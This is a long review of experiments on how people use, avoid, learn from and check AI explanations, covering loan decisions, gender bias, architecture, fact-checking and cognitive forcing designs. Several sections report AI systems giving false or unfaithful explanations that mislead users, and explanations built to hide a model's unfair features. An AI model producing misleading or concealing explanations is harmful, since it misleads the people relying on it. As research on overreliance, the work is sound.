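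Participants who saw gendered highlights were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than those who saw job-related ones, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. Those who considered their model least fair overrode 52% of its suggestions, compared with 31% among those who considered it fairest. But people who thought their model less fair rejected more of both its correct and its wrong suggestions, in about the same proportion. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw no explanations (59.5%), job-related highlights (56.9%) and gendered highlights (58.0%).

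Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap from about 19 points to 9.7, because participants made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

By narrowing the gap, the gendered highlights made decisions fairer if fairness means spreading the burden of mistakes evenly. But they also led participants to mistake some male professors for teachers, and those men might not consider the result fairer. Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, says the explanations led to neither better nor fairer decisions. The improvement also depended on the AI's errors following the stereotype. If its errors had gone the other way, the same urge to counter the stereotype could have widened the gap.

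Seeing that a model used gender made people resist its bias in one experiment but approve fewer women for loans in the other. The tasks may explain the difference. People can form their own opinion about whether a biography describes a professor, but amateurs have little idea whether a stranger will repay a loan, so they may have treated the bar chart as evidence about the borrower. Nobody has tested this by showing both forms of explanation for the same task.

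Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing. Explanations from a biased model made people's decisions more unfair there too, and the effect continued after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

### Explanations that hide the unfair feature

In all these experiments, the researchers wanted the explanations to show what the model used, but a company with something to hide may not. In a 2020 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, explanations that hid the unfair features of a bail model made 47 law students more willing to trust it. The students had more relevant training than most people who receive explanations, but legal training doesn't help someone notice a feature that the explanation leaves out.

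Schoeffer and colleagues' results suggest that hiding a feature from an explanation would also affect people's decisions. If people override a model less often when its reasons look relevant to the task, a company could reduce overrides by showing its staff only those reasons.

Goyal's and Schoeffer's experiments used simple models (logistic regression), where a feature's contribution can be read directly from its weight, so faithful explanations are easy to produce. The explanations that today's language models write aren't guaranteed to be faithful, and may leave out a feature even if no one meant to hide it.

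### Choosing not to look

Experiments that display an explanation automatically cannot show whether people would have opened it, a gap that research since 2025 has addressed. In Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. According to Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026), the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

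In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid, which gave them a reason to follow the AI. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the predictions and less interested in the explanations than those with a fixed bonus. They were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid an explanation, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. The difference was clearest when participants knew that the explanation might concern race and gender.

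Chan's results count against a simpler account, in which participants paid for repayment avoided explanations only because they had already decided to follow the AI and had no use for them. One version of the experiment, described in the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even. If explanations were merely useless to these participants, they should have avoided them just as much in this version, but the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared.

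Chan therefore describes the behaviour as wilful ignorance. As Sharot and Sunstein's framework predicts, people may avoid information that would make them feel bad, and here the explanation would have forced them to choose between their bonus and their principles. This motive is inferred from the pattern of choices. Pay explains only a small part of the avoidance, since many people with nothing to gain from ignorance skipped the explanation too.

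Participants who avoided explanations had some reason to expect an uncomfortable choice. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most people who learned of the bias still followed the AI.

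Other participants disapproved of choosing not to know. When they could reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

A second experiment removed the conflict with fairness and found that people still undervalued explanations. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had labelled a borrower high-risk because of a two-year gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

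Finding a proxy takes the same kind of reasoning. A loan officer who knows which colleges admit only women can recognise a bar for "university" as a sign of gender bias, but has to connect that knowledge to the explanation. One of Goyal's participants came close to making this connection. They thought an applicant's college was for women only, but did not know how to tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

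### Relying on users to find bias

Many researchers and policymakers have recommended explanations on the assumption that they help people correct an AI's bias. But bias is hard for the people reading them to detect. A rejected loan applicant has the strongest motive to look for discrimination, but sees only one decision. A loan officer sees many, but may earn more by not checking them closely, and often won't know the applicants' race or have time to count approvals.

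An auditor with the lender's records can find a gap in approval rates by counting approvals, without reading any explanations. Measuring error rates takes longer because the auditor must wait to see who repays. The auditor also never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Detecting a model's reliance on spurious features requires a direct test, such as adding the hospital tag to an X-ray and checking whether the prediction changes.

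Explanations are more useful when someone already suspects a particular problem. An auditor who has found that a lender approves too few women can use them to look for the features responsible. Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise anyone who suspects a visible spurious feature to examine explanations for inputs that contain it. Even then, explanations can raise false alarms, so a highlighted tag is only a reason to run the direct test. Users can help by reporting suspicions an auditor would not have thought of, such as that a model gives unusual weight to a particular college.

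None of these experiments studied people who believed an AI had discriminated against them. Such people might search harder than participants judging strangers' loans for a small payment. They might also see bias where there is none, as Schoeffer's participants did when they rejected correct suggestions because of the highlighted words.

Altiorem, summarizing Chan's study, suggests requiring explanations in some cases or giving auditors access to them. If loan officers had to read every explanation, they could no longer avoid finding out about the bias. But Goyal's participants could not choose to avoid the explanations, and those who saw them approved fewer women than those who saw none. A lender that introduced such a rule would need to compare its approval rates before and after.

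## What do people learn from explanations, and what happens when these are wrong?

People who consult an explanation to learn want to do better later, often without the AI. To measure whether they do, researchers have to take the AI away and test them on new cases. Most of the experiments described so far measured only the decisions people made while they could see the explanation.

### Learning the subject and learning the model

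An explanation can teach people about the subject or about how the model behaves. Suppose a student preparing for a biology exam uses a program that calls any bird photographed on water a duck. A faithful explanation would highlight the water. The student could then learn to predict the program's answers, including its mistakes, but would learn nothing about ducks. An explanation that described the bill and webbed feet would teach the student about ducks but mislead them about how the program works.

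Learners will struggle to notice either kind of error because they usually trust the AI already, as the *EUCA* interviews suggested, and lack the knowledge that would reveal a mistake. If an AI labels a house Georgian and explains that flowing, plant-like ornament is typical of the style, an architect will object, but a beginner may accept the explanation. If the beginner later finds out that the house really is Georgian, the explanation will seem to be confirmed.

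### Explanations with and without a recommendation

People may learn nothing from an explanation even when it is true. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people two meals and asked which had more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Three questions tested each fact, to measure what people knew beforehand, how they did with help, and what they knew afterwards.

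The help came from a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, and the form of the help differed in each of three experiments. For comparison, participants answered some questions without help and then heard only whether they were right. The table gives each improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who went from 60% to 80% correct would score 0.5.

| Form of help | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without help |
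|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms helped at the time, but people learned from the assistant only when it gave no recommendation. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants had the same result.

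Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people given a recommendation could follow it without thinking about the explanation. Those told only that avocados are high in fat had to find the avocado and work out what it meant for the question. The wording of the explanations can't account for the difference, because people who received the same kind of explanation as feedback, after answering and learning whether they were right, improved by 0.32 to 0.35.

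The form that taught people most also had a more prominent explanation, because on-screen arrows pointed to it instead of to an answer. The session took about six minutes, so the results don't show what people remembered a week later. Participants were also not trying to learn about nutrition in particular, and many took part to see how they compared with others. Someone studying for an exam might read an explanation carefully even with the answer beside it.

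Because the assistant never made a mistake, the experiments can't show what people would have learned from a false explanation. If people learn more when they have to work with an explanation, removing the recommendation might also make them learn more from explanations that are false.

More recent research on language models supports this. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam taken without it than students who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

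### Explaining why a likely mistake is wrong

People can also learn when the AI does recommend an answer, if the explanation addresses the mistake they would probably have made. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed every reason for recommending pilates. A contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

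The researchers used a model trained on other laypeople's choices to predict the likely mistake. They analysed results from 628 participants, who answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without AI |
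|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with a likely mistake than from ordinary explanations. The advantage over contrasts with a random exercise was not quite significant, so it is less certain that predicting the mistake well makes a difference. The comparison with people who had no AI may also be somewhat too favourable to the groups with AI help, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% and the paper describes this rule only for those groups.

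The better explanations, which contrasted the AI's choice with a likely mistake, didn't protect people from bad advice. The AI was wrong about four of the 14 characters, and for those its contrastive explanations gave reasons for choosing one wrong exercise over another. Participants followed the wrong advice about 58% of the time, whether the explanation was ordinary or contrastive. On those questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The final test measured overall skill, so it can't show whether the four bad explanations taught anyone something false.

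Participants also had little idea of how much they were learning. How competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less.

Buçinca and colleagues tested people in the same session, so it is also unclear how long such gains last. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), an earlier experiment on classifying images, found that explanations improved people's performance while they worked with the AI but did not notably improve their long-term knowledge.

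### What remains after a false explanation

In the experiments above, any false explanations accompanied wrong advice. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) paired false explanations with correct answers to isolate the effect of the explanations. They showed 160 people photographs of Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings. GPT-4o wrote the explanations and named each building's style, correctly in every case the participants saw.

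The false explanations described features of the wrong style, and the researchers made sure that participants could not tell they were false just by looking at the picture. But participants could reopen a correct description of each style while they worked, which many learners would not be able to do.

The 40 participants in each group classified six buildings alone, then 12 with their assigned form of help, then six more alone. Afterward, they described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people.

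| Help | Correct with the help | Correct afterwards, without AI | Score for the written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer and true explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right answer and false explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that false explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. In the final test, people who had seen false explanations scored 9 points below those who had seen true ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. From the first test to the last, people with true explanations improved by 13.7 points and people with false ones by 11.2, which implies that the gap was already nearly 7 points before anyone saw an explanation.

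People who received only the right answers improved by 13.8 points, as much as those who also had true explanations. Most of the learning probably came, therefore, from seeing 12 correctly labelled buildings. Those examples may have taught people to recognise the styles even when the explanations beside them were wrong.

The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen false explanations described the styles significantly less accurately than people who had seen only the answers. They also scored lower than people who had seen true explanations or had no AI, but these differences were not significant. False explanations may therefore harm people's ability to describe a subject more than their ability to recognise examples of it. This would matter to a student who must justify an answer, or to a doctor who will teach others.

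The grades measured how accurate each description was, not whether participants repeated the particular falsehoods they had read. Some may have remembered false features, while others may have become confused and written less. Participants wrote their descriptions minutes after the task, so the experiment also doesn't show how long false beliefs last.

Participants seem to have had little sense that anything was wrong. On average, they rated their trust in the AI at 47% after false explanations and 49% after true ones. But while they had the AI's help, people with false explanations were right less often than people with true ones, which means they rejected more of its correct answers. Some of them may have noticed that the explanation didn't fit and mistakenly concluded that the answer was wrong too.

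### Predicting an AI from partly wrong explanations

An explanation of a model can be partly right, and designers need to know how much error people can tolerate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people who had to learn how a simulated AI sorted curves into two classes. The AI chose the class by whether a short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so people needed a heatmap to find the section that mattered. The heatmap didn't show which class the AI would choose.

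The researchers defined correctness as the share of the highlighted area that lay over the decisive section. They made a heatmap 70% correct by moving the highlight sideways until 30% of it covered an irrelevant part of the curve. The heatmaps looked equally convincing at every level of correctness. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level, practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

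| Correctness of the heatmaps | Predictions that matched the AI | Participants who could describe the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Heatmaps that were 70% correct were almost useless, since people could have predicted 50% of the answers by guessing. Making the heatmaps less correct than that had no clear further effect, and the study was too small to settle whether 85% was worse than 100%. As correctness fell, fewer people did well, while the rest stayed near chance. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, but nobody did so with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct.

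People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did. Across these two groups, that is about 38 of 98 people, although none of them could predict the AI well.

People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43). When the heatmaps were less correct, most of the correlations were close to zero. A learner therefore can't rely on a feeling of understanding to detect a bad explanation.

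People who could predict the AI did not always know its rule, either. Of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have learned to use the highlight without understanding what the AI was doing, while others may have understood it but struggled to describe a pattern in a curve.

How wrong an explanation can be before it stops being useful will differ between tasks. A highlight shifted sideways can draw attention to an irrelevant peak and lead the reader to the wrong conclusion, whereas someone given ten reasons, three of them false, might still learn the other seven. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't say whether a poor one is worse than none.

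The simulated AI always followed the true rule, so unlike in the duck example, learning about the AI was the same as learning about the curves.

### Checking claims ten days later

Language models now help people decide whether claims in the news are true, and some of their developers hope that users will learn to check claims for themselves. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested this with a fact-checking system of that name, which retrieves evidence and summarises it with a language model. The 961 American participants belonged to one of four groups:

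- Summary: Althea gave a verdict with its supporting evidence and sources.
- Guided exploration: participants chose what to look at, such as a source's reliability or the arguments on each side, and updated their judgement as they went.
- Own search: participants checked the claim with whatever websites and tools they normally used.
- Unrelated news: participants read other articles and checked nothing.

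Participants who came back ten days later judged claims without Althea. The own-search group saw only new claims, while everyone else saw a mix of new claims and ones they had judged before.

| Group | Correct straight after the task | Repeated claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
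| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Althea's help worked well at the time, but most of the benefit was gone ten days later, even for claims people had already judged. On new claims, people who used Althea did no better than people who read unrelated news. The researchers assigned people to the three groups at random, so this result is fairly reliable for a single session with this system.

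Churina and colleagues also conclude that the help that most improves accuracy at the time is the least likely to leave people able to check claims alone. That conclusion depends on the own-search group, for which the evidence is much weaker. The researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random alongside the others. Only 45.8% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who did may have been unusually keen or able. The researchers report that the group's advantage remained after a worst-case adjustment for dropouts, but this adjustment can't make up for the lack of random assignment.

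It is also unclear how these participants could have learned so much. Nobody told them which claims were true, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. They had practised searching, but the follow-up asked them to judge claims without any tools. Some may have searched anyway, as they had been invited to do in the first session, which would help explain why they scored about the same in both.

Ten days later, people who had explored the evidence with Althea's guidance kept up more of their checking habits than people who had read a summary, but this didn't make them more accurate. Guided exploration might have been expected to teach more, since the people who learned about nutrition were those who had to reach their own conclusion. But the paper describes this version of Althea in one place as withholding a verdict and in another as giving one after the evidence. If participants did see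 a verdict, the result fits Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learn little from an explanation that comes with a recommendation.

The Althea groups' confidence fell from about 4.4 to 3.75 out of 5 as their accuracy fell. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests people didn't leave with a lasting, mistaken belief in their own skill.

A smaller, longer study had a similar result. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Churina et al., 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Talking to an AI about news items immediately improved their judgements, but four weeks later their unaided accuracy had fallen, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fake items. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

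### A theory of checking and retention

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory suggests why help that works at the time might teach people so little. The theory has been simulated on computers but not yet tested on people. It covers practice in which a person judges a claim with an AI's verdict available, then reads a correct explanation from another source. According to the theory, what people retain depends mainly on the checks they make themselves before reading that explanation.

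One example is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. Someone who asks whether the trial studied the right people has checked the claim, even if they reach the wrong answer, but copying the AI's verdict doesn't count as a check even when the verdict is right. Both people learn something from reading the explanation afterwards, but the theory assumes that the person who copied learns much less.

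People will check less if they think the AI is reliable. In the theory, their estimate of its reliability combines what they have been told with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (*kr* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *r* is the stated reliability, *k* is the weight the person gives that statement, measured in verdicts, and *m* is how many of the *n* verdicts seen so far were right. Suppose someone hears that an AI is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as ten verdicts. If they then see 24 verdicts, all of them right, their estimate rises to (8 + 24) / 34, or 94%, and they will check less often than at the start.

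Telling people that an AI makes mistakes should therefore improve their later judgement, even if it never makes one, because they will check more. Their judgement should improve more if the AI does make mistakes, because their doubt will last longer. Both effects should disappear if the task requires people to check, for example by asking them which change to the trial would alter the conclusion.

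Simulated people checked 16% of claims when told that the AI was always right, 40% when warned of errors that never came, and 57% when the AI did make errors. Compared with the first group, the typical gain 90 days later was 2.4 percentage points from the warning, 3.6 from real errors and 5.8 from a task that required checking. These figures follow from the theory's assumptions and are not evidence that real people behave this way.

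The theory also holds that people should learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it, whether they distrusted the AI, wanted to learn or had no choice. Trattner supports this with classic experiments in which people who processed words in the same way remembered about as many of them whether or not they had been told to learn them.

The main alternative account is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more closely, in which case motives would still matter. The two accounts differ only in how much doubt helps when people have to check, and the difference is small, so an experiment would need about 530 people in each group to rule out an effect of 2 percentage points.

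The nutrition experiments do not fit the theory well. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation had to think about the meals first, yet they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Trattner argues that the theory does not cover this result because the AI gave its explanation with its recommendation, before people knew whether they had been right, but most people receive AI explanations this way.

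A correct explanation from another source is what learners most often lack. When a person's check fails, such an explanation helps them learn by showing what they got wrong. If the explanation comes from the AI and is false, the person may check the evidence, reach the right conclusion and then abandon it because of the explanation.

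## Does changing the user's aim or the interface improve detection?

People who disagree with an AI catch far more of its errors than people who agree with it, but the two groups face different cases, so this doesn't show that wanting to settle a disagreement makes people better at checking. In the earlier example of 100 scans, a doctor who ignored every explanation and always kept their own first answer would catch all 14 of the AI's errors in the cases where they disagreed with it and none of the 6 where they agreed.

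People who check to learn also differ in what they know. A student who accepts a false statement about ducks may have read it as carefully as a biologist who rejects it. Comparing people who check for different reasons therefore mixes the effect of motive with the effects of the cases and the reader's knowledge.

### An experiment that would isolate the motive

Researchers could separate these effects by giving everyone the same cases and explanations and assigning the purpose at random. For example, every participant might read an AI's decisions about the same 12 loan applicants, with its reasons. The researchers would give each group a different task:

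- Work out who is right, because a colleague has reached the opposite decision.
- Confirm the decision before it becomes final, because a colleague has reached the same one.
- Find out whether the AI treats women unfairly.
- Learn to judge applicants without the AI.

Every group would see explanations with the same planted errors, such as convincing reasons for a wrong decision, a false fact about lending beside a right decision, and a reason that served as a proxy for gender. Participants would mark anything they thought was wrong. The researchers would also count how often people marked sound explanations, because a group that distrusted everything would find more errors without being better at recognising them.

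Disagreement with the AI is the hardest purpose to assign, because it normally depends on a person's own answer, and people may not defend a colleague's answer as they would their own. The researchers could ask everyone to answer first, then compare the purposes separately for cases where the person and the AI agreed and cases where they disagreed. In the bias task, asking people to look for unfair treatment of women gives them both a purpose and information about what to look for. To separate the two effects, another group would need the same information without the purpose.

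If each person judged one planted error, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors that people notice.

A search found no experiment that assigns people these four purposes and measures how well they detect misleading explanations. In the closest studies, people are told that the AI makes errors, held responsible for the decision, or given different incentives and time limits.

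### Better judgement or more doubt?

A change to the task or the interface can reduce overreliance just by making people doubt everything the AI tells them, in which case they will also reject more of its right answers. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates better judgement from greater doubt. It takes the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, and converts each to a z-score, a position on a bell curve. The difference between the two z-scores measures the person's sensitivity, which is how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The average of the two measures how readily they accept answers of either kind.

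Suppose someone accepts 80% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.84 and 0, so their sensitivity, which is the difference between the two, is 0.84. If a warning led them to accept 65% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, overreliance would fall by 18 percentage points, but their sensitivity would barely change.

A single overall score can also improve because people accept more right advice, even if they are no better at rejecting wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A combined measure of appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 points, but the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell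 good advice from bad.

### Warnings and responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to assigning people a reason for checking. It asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

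The researchers randomly gave people one of three sets of instructions. Everyone learned how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems can make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

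The group that had read about errors checked more, measured by time, clicks and pages visited. The group that had read about responsibility did not check more, although they felt more responsible than the comparison group (3.5 versus 2.6 out of 5). Both groups had been told to verify, so the reason for verifying seems to have mattered. Expecting errors gives people something to look for, but those who only have to justify a choice may be able to point to the dashboard's rating.

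However, more checking doesn't necessarily mean better detection. People who visited more of the most detailed pages chose more of the suitable applicants (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for the two jobs), but this may be because more careful or capable participants did both. The score counted every suitable applicant that people chose, so it didn't separately measure how many planted errors they noticed. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly, but such ratings were only weakly related to how much people had checked.

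*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false statements by AI systems. General warnings, like those chatbots usually carry, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tended to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

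Blanchard and colleagues point out that a person can be sceptical without checking, check without finding the error, or find nothing wrong and still reject the answer. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people followed the AI. If a warning doesn't change how often people follow the AI, researchers can't tell whether they ignored the warning or checked and missed the error.

Many people may already know what a general warning about AI mistakes tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show how often people actually check or how many mistakes they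 find.

A general reminder did help in one case. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in photographed jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might have incomplete information.

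On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than those who saw ordinary advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. On the jars, the reminder made people give less weight to the advice but didn't make them better at judging when to use it. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the benefit may not last once people have seen the same reminder many times.

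The researchers also tried highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. This reduced overreliance on the model's advice in the logic questions. People also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. A word can have a low probability just because other words would express the same meaning, so the highlights may have drawn attention to the wrong parts of the advice.

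### Changing the question

The question researchers ask can also change what people examine. While designing the experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) watched five people think aloud as they used an AI fact-checker. The first three had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence but paid little attention to the AI's verdict or reasons. The researchers then asked the last two to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. These two paid more attention to the AI.

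This fits the idea that people look for different things when their task changes. But the observation comes from five people, and the researchers changed the question and the time limit at the same time. They then used the new question for everyone in the main experiment, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing it.

In that experiment, 208 people used 73.4% of the AI's right predictions and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Giving people written reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference to these rates, but it did affect how they checked. Without written reasons, 83% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had them. The reasons seem to have replaced some of the reading without a measurable loss of accuracy. All participants could see the evidence, so Warren and colleagues can't say how much the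 evidence improved detection.

### Higher stakes and less time

Payment can give people a reason to check, as the maze experiments showed, but it may not help if they don't know what to look for. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, before and after seeing an AI's judgement. People working alone judge about 55% of such reviews correctly. The AI judged about half of the experiment's reviews correctly.

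Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the first, every correct answer earned 50 cents. In the second, every wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, people earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no explanation, highlighted words, or written reasons from ChatGPT. The table shows how the penalty and the time limit changed behaviour compared with the first condition.

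| Explanation | Risk of losing money | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept right answers less often when the AI was wrong | Kept right answers less often when the AI was wrong |
| Highlighted words | Switched to right advice more often | Switched to right advice less often and kept right answers less often |
| Written reasons | Switched to right advice less often and kept right answers less often | Switched to right advice less often and kept right answers less often |

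The clearest losses came when people with written reasons had a time limit. Without pressure, written reasons had helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but this benefit disappeared under either kind of pressure. ChatGPT had written the reasons to support whichever label the AI gave, so its arguments for wrong labels may have been less convincing.

The risk of losing money led people to spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They had no reliable way to recognise a deceptive review, so extra care could do little to help.

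With the time limit, people took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the other conditions. Haduong and Smith suggest that they rushed and relied more on the AI. One participant admitted doing so, but this can't be the whole explanation, because people would then also have switched to the AI's right answers more often, and those with explanations did so less often. Their choices seem to have depended less on whether the advice was good.

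In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus in a different way. They asked 192 people to question a language model about difficult topics such as medicine and contract law. Everyone could earn an extra £6 if imitating their way of questioning made the same model much more accurate on similar questions, but the researchers told only half of them. Knowing about the bonus did not significantly affect people's accuracy or how far they moved towards the model's answer. Nobody's questioning met the standard for the bonus, so it may have been too hard to earn even for people who tried.

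### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also encourage checking without knowing why someone is using the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for doing this, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. One required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it. The third showed the suggestion only when they clicked a button.

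For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, listed the ingredients it had recognised, and explained how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. A careful participant could notice that this ingredient was in the photograph but missing from the list.

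The next table compares the three designs with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Designs that prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

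The designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also accepted right advice less often. The AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that people found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals when they saw the suggestion immediately, and 67% with the other designs. Acceptance therefore fell by about 5 percentage points for right advice and 16 for wrong advice. On these rough figures, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which suggests that people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more doubtful. The researchers did not test this directly.

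Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At these rates, the designs would make people less accurate overall with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time. They could still be useful if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

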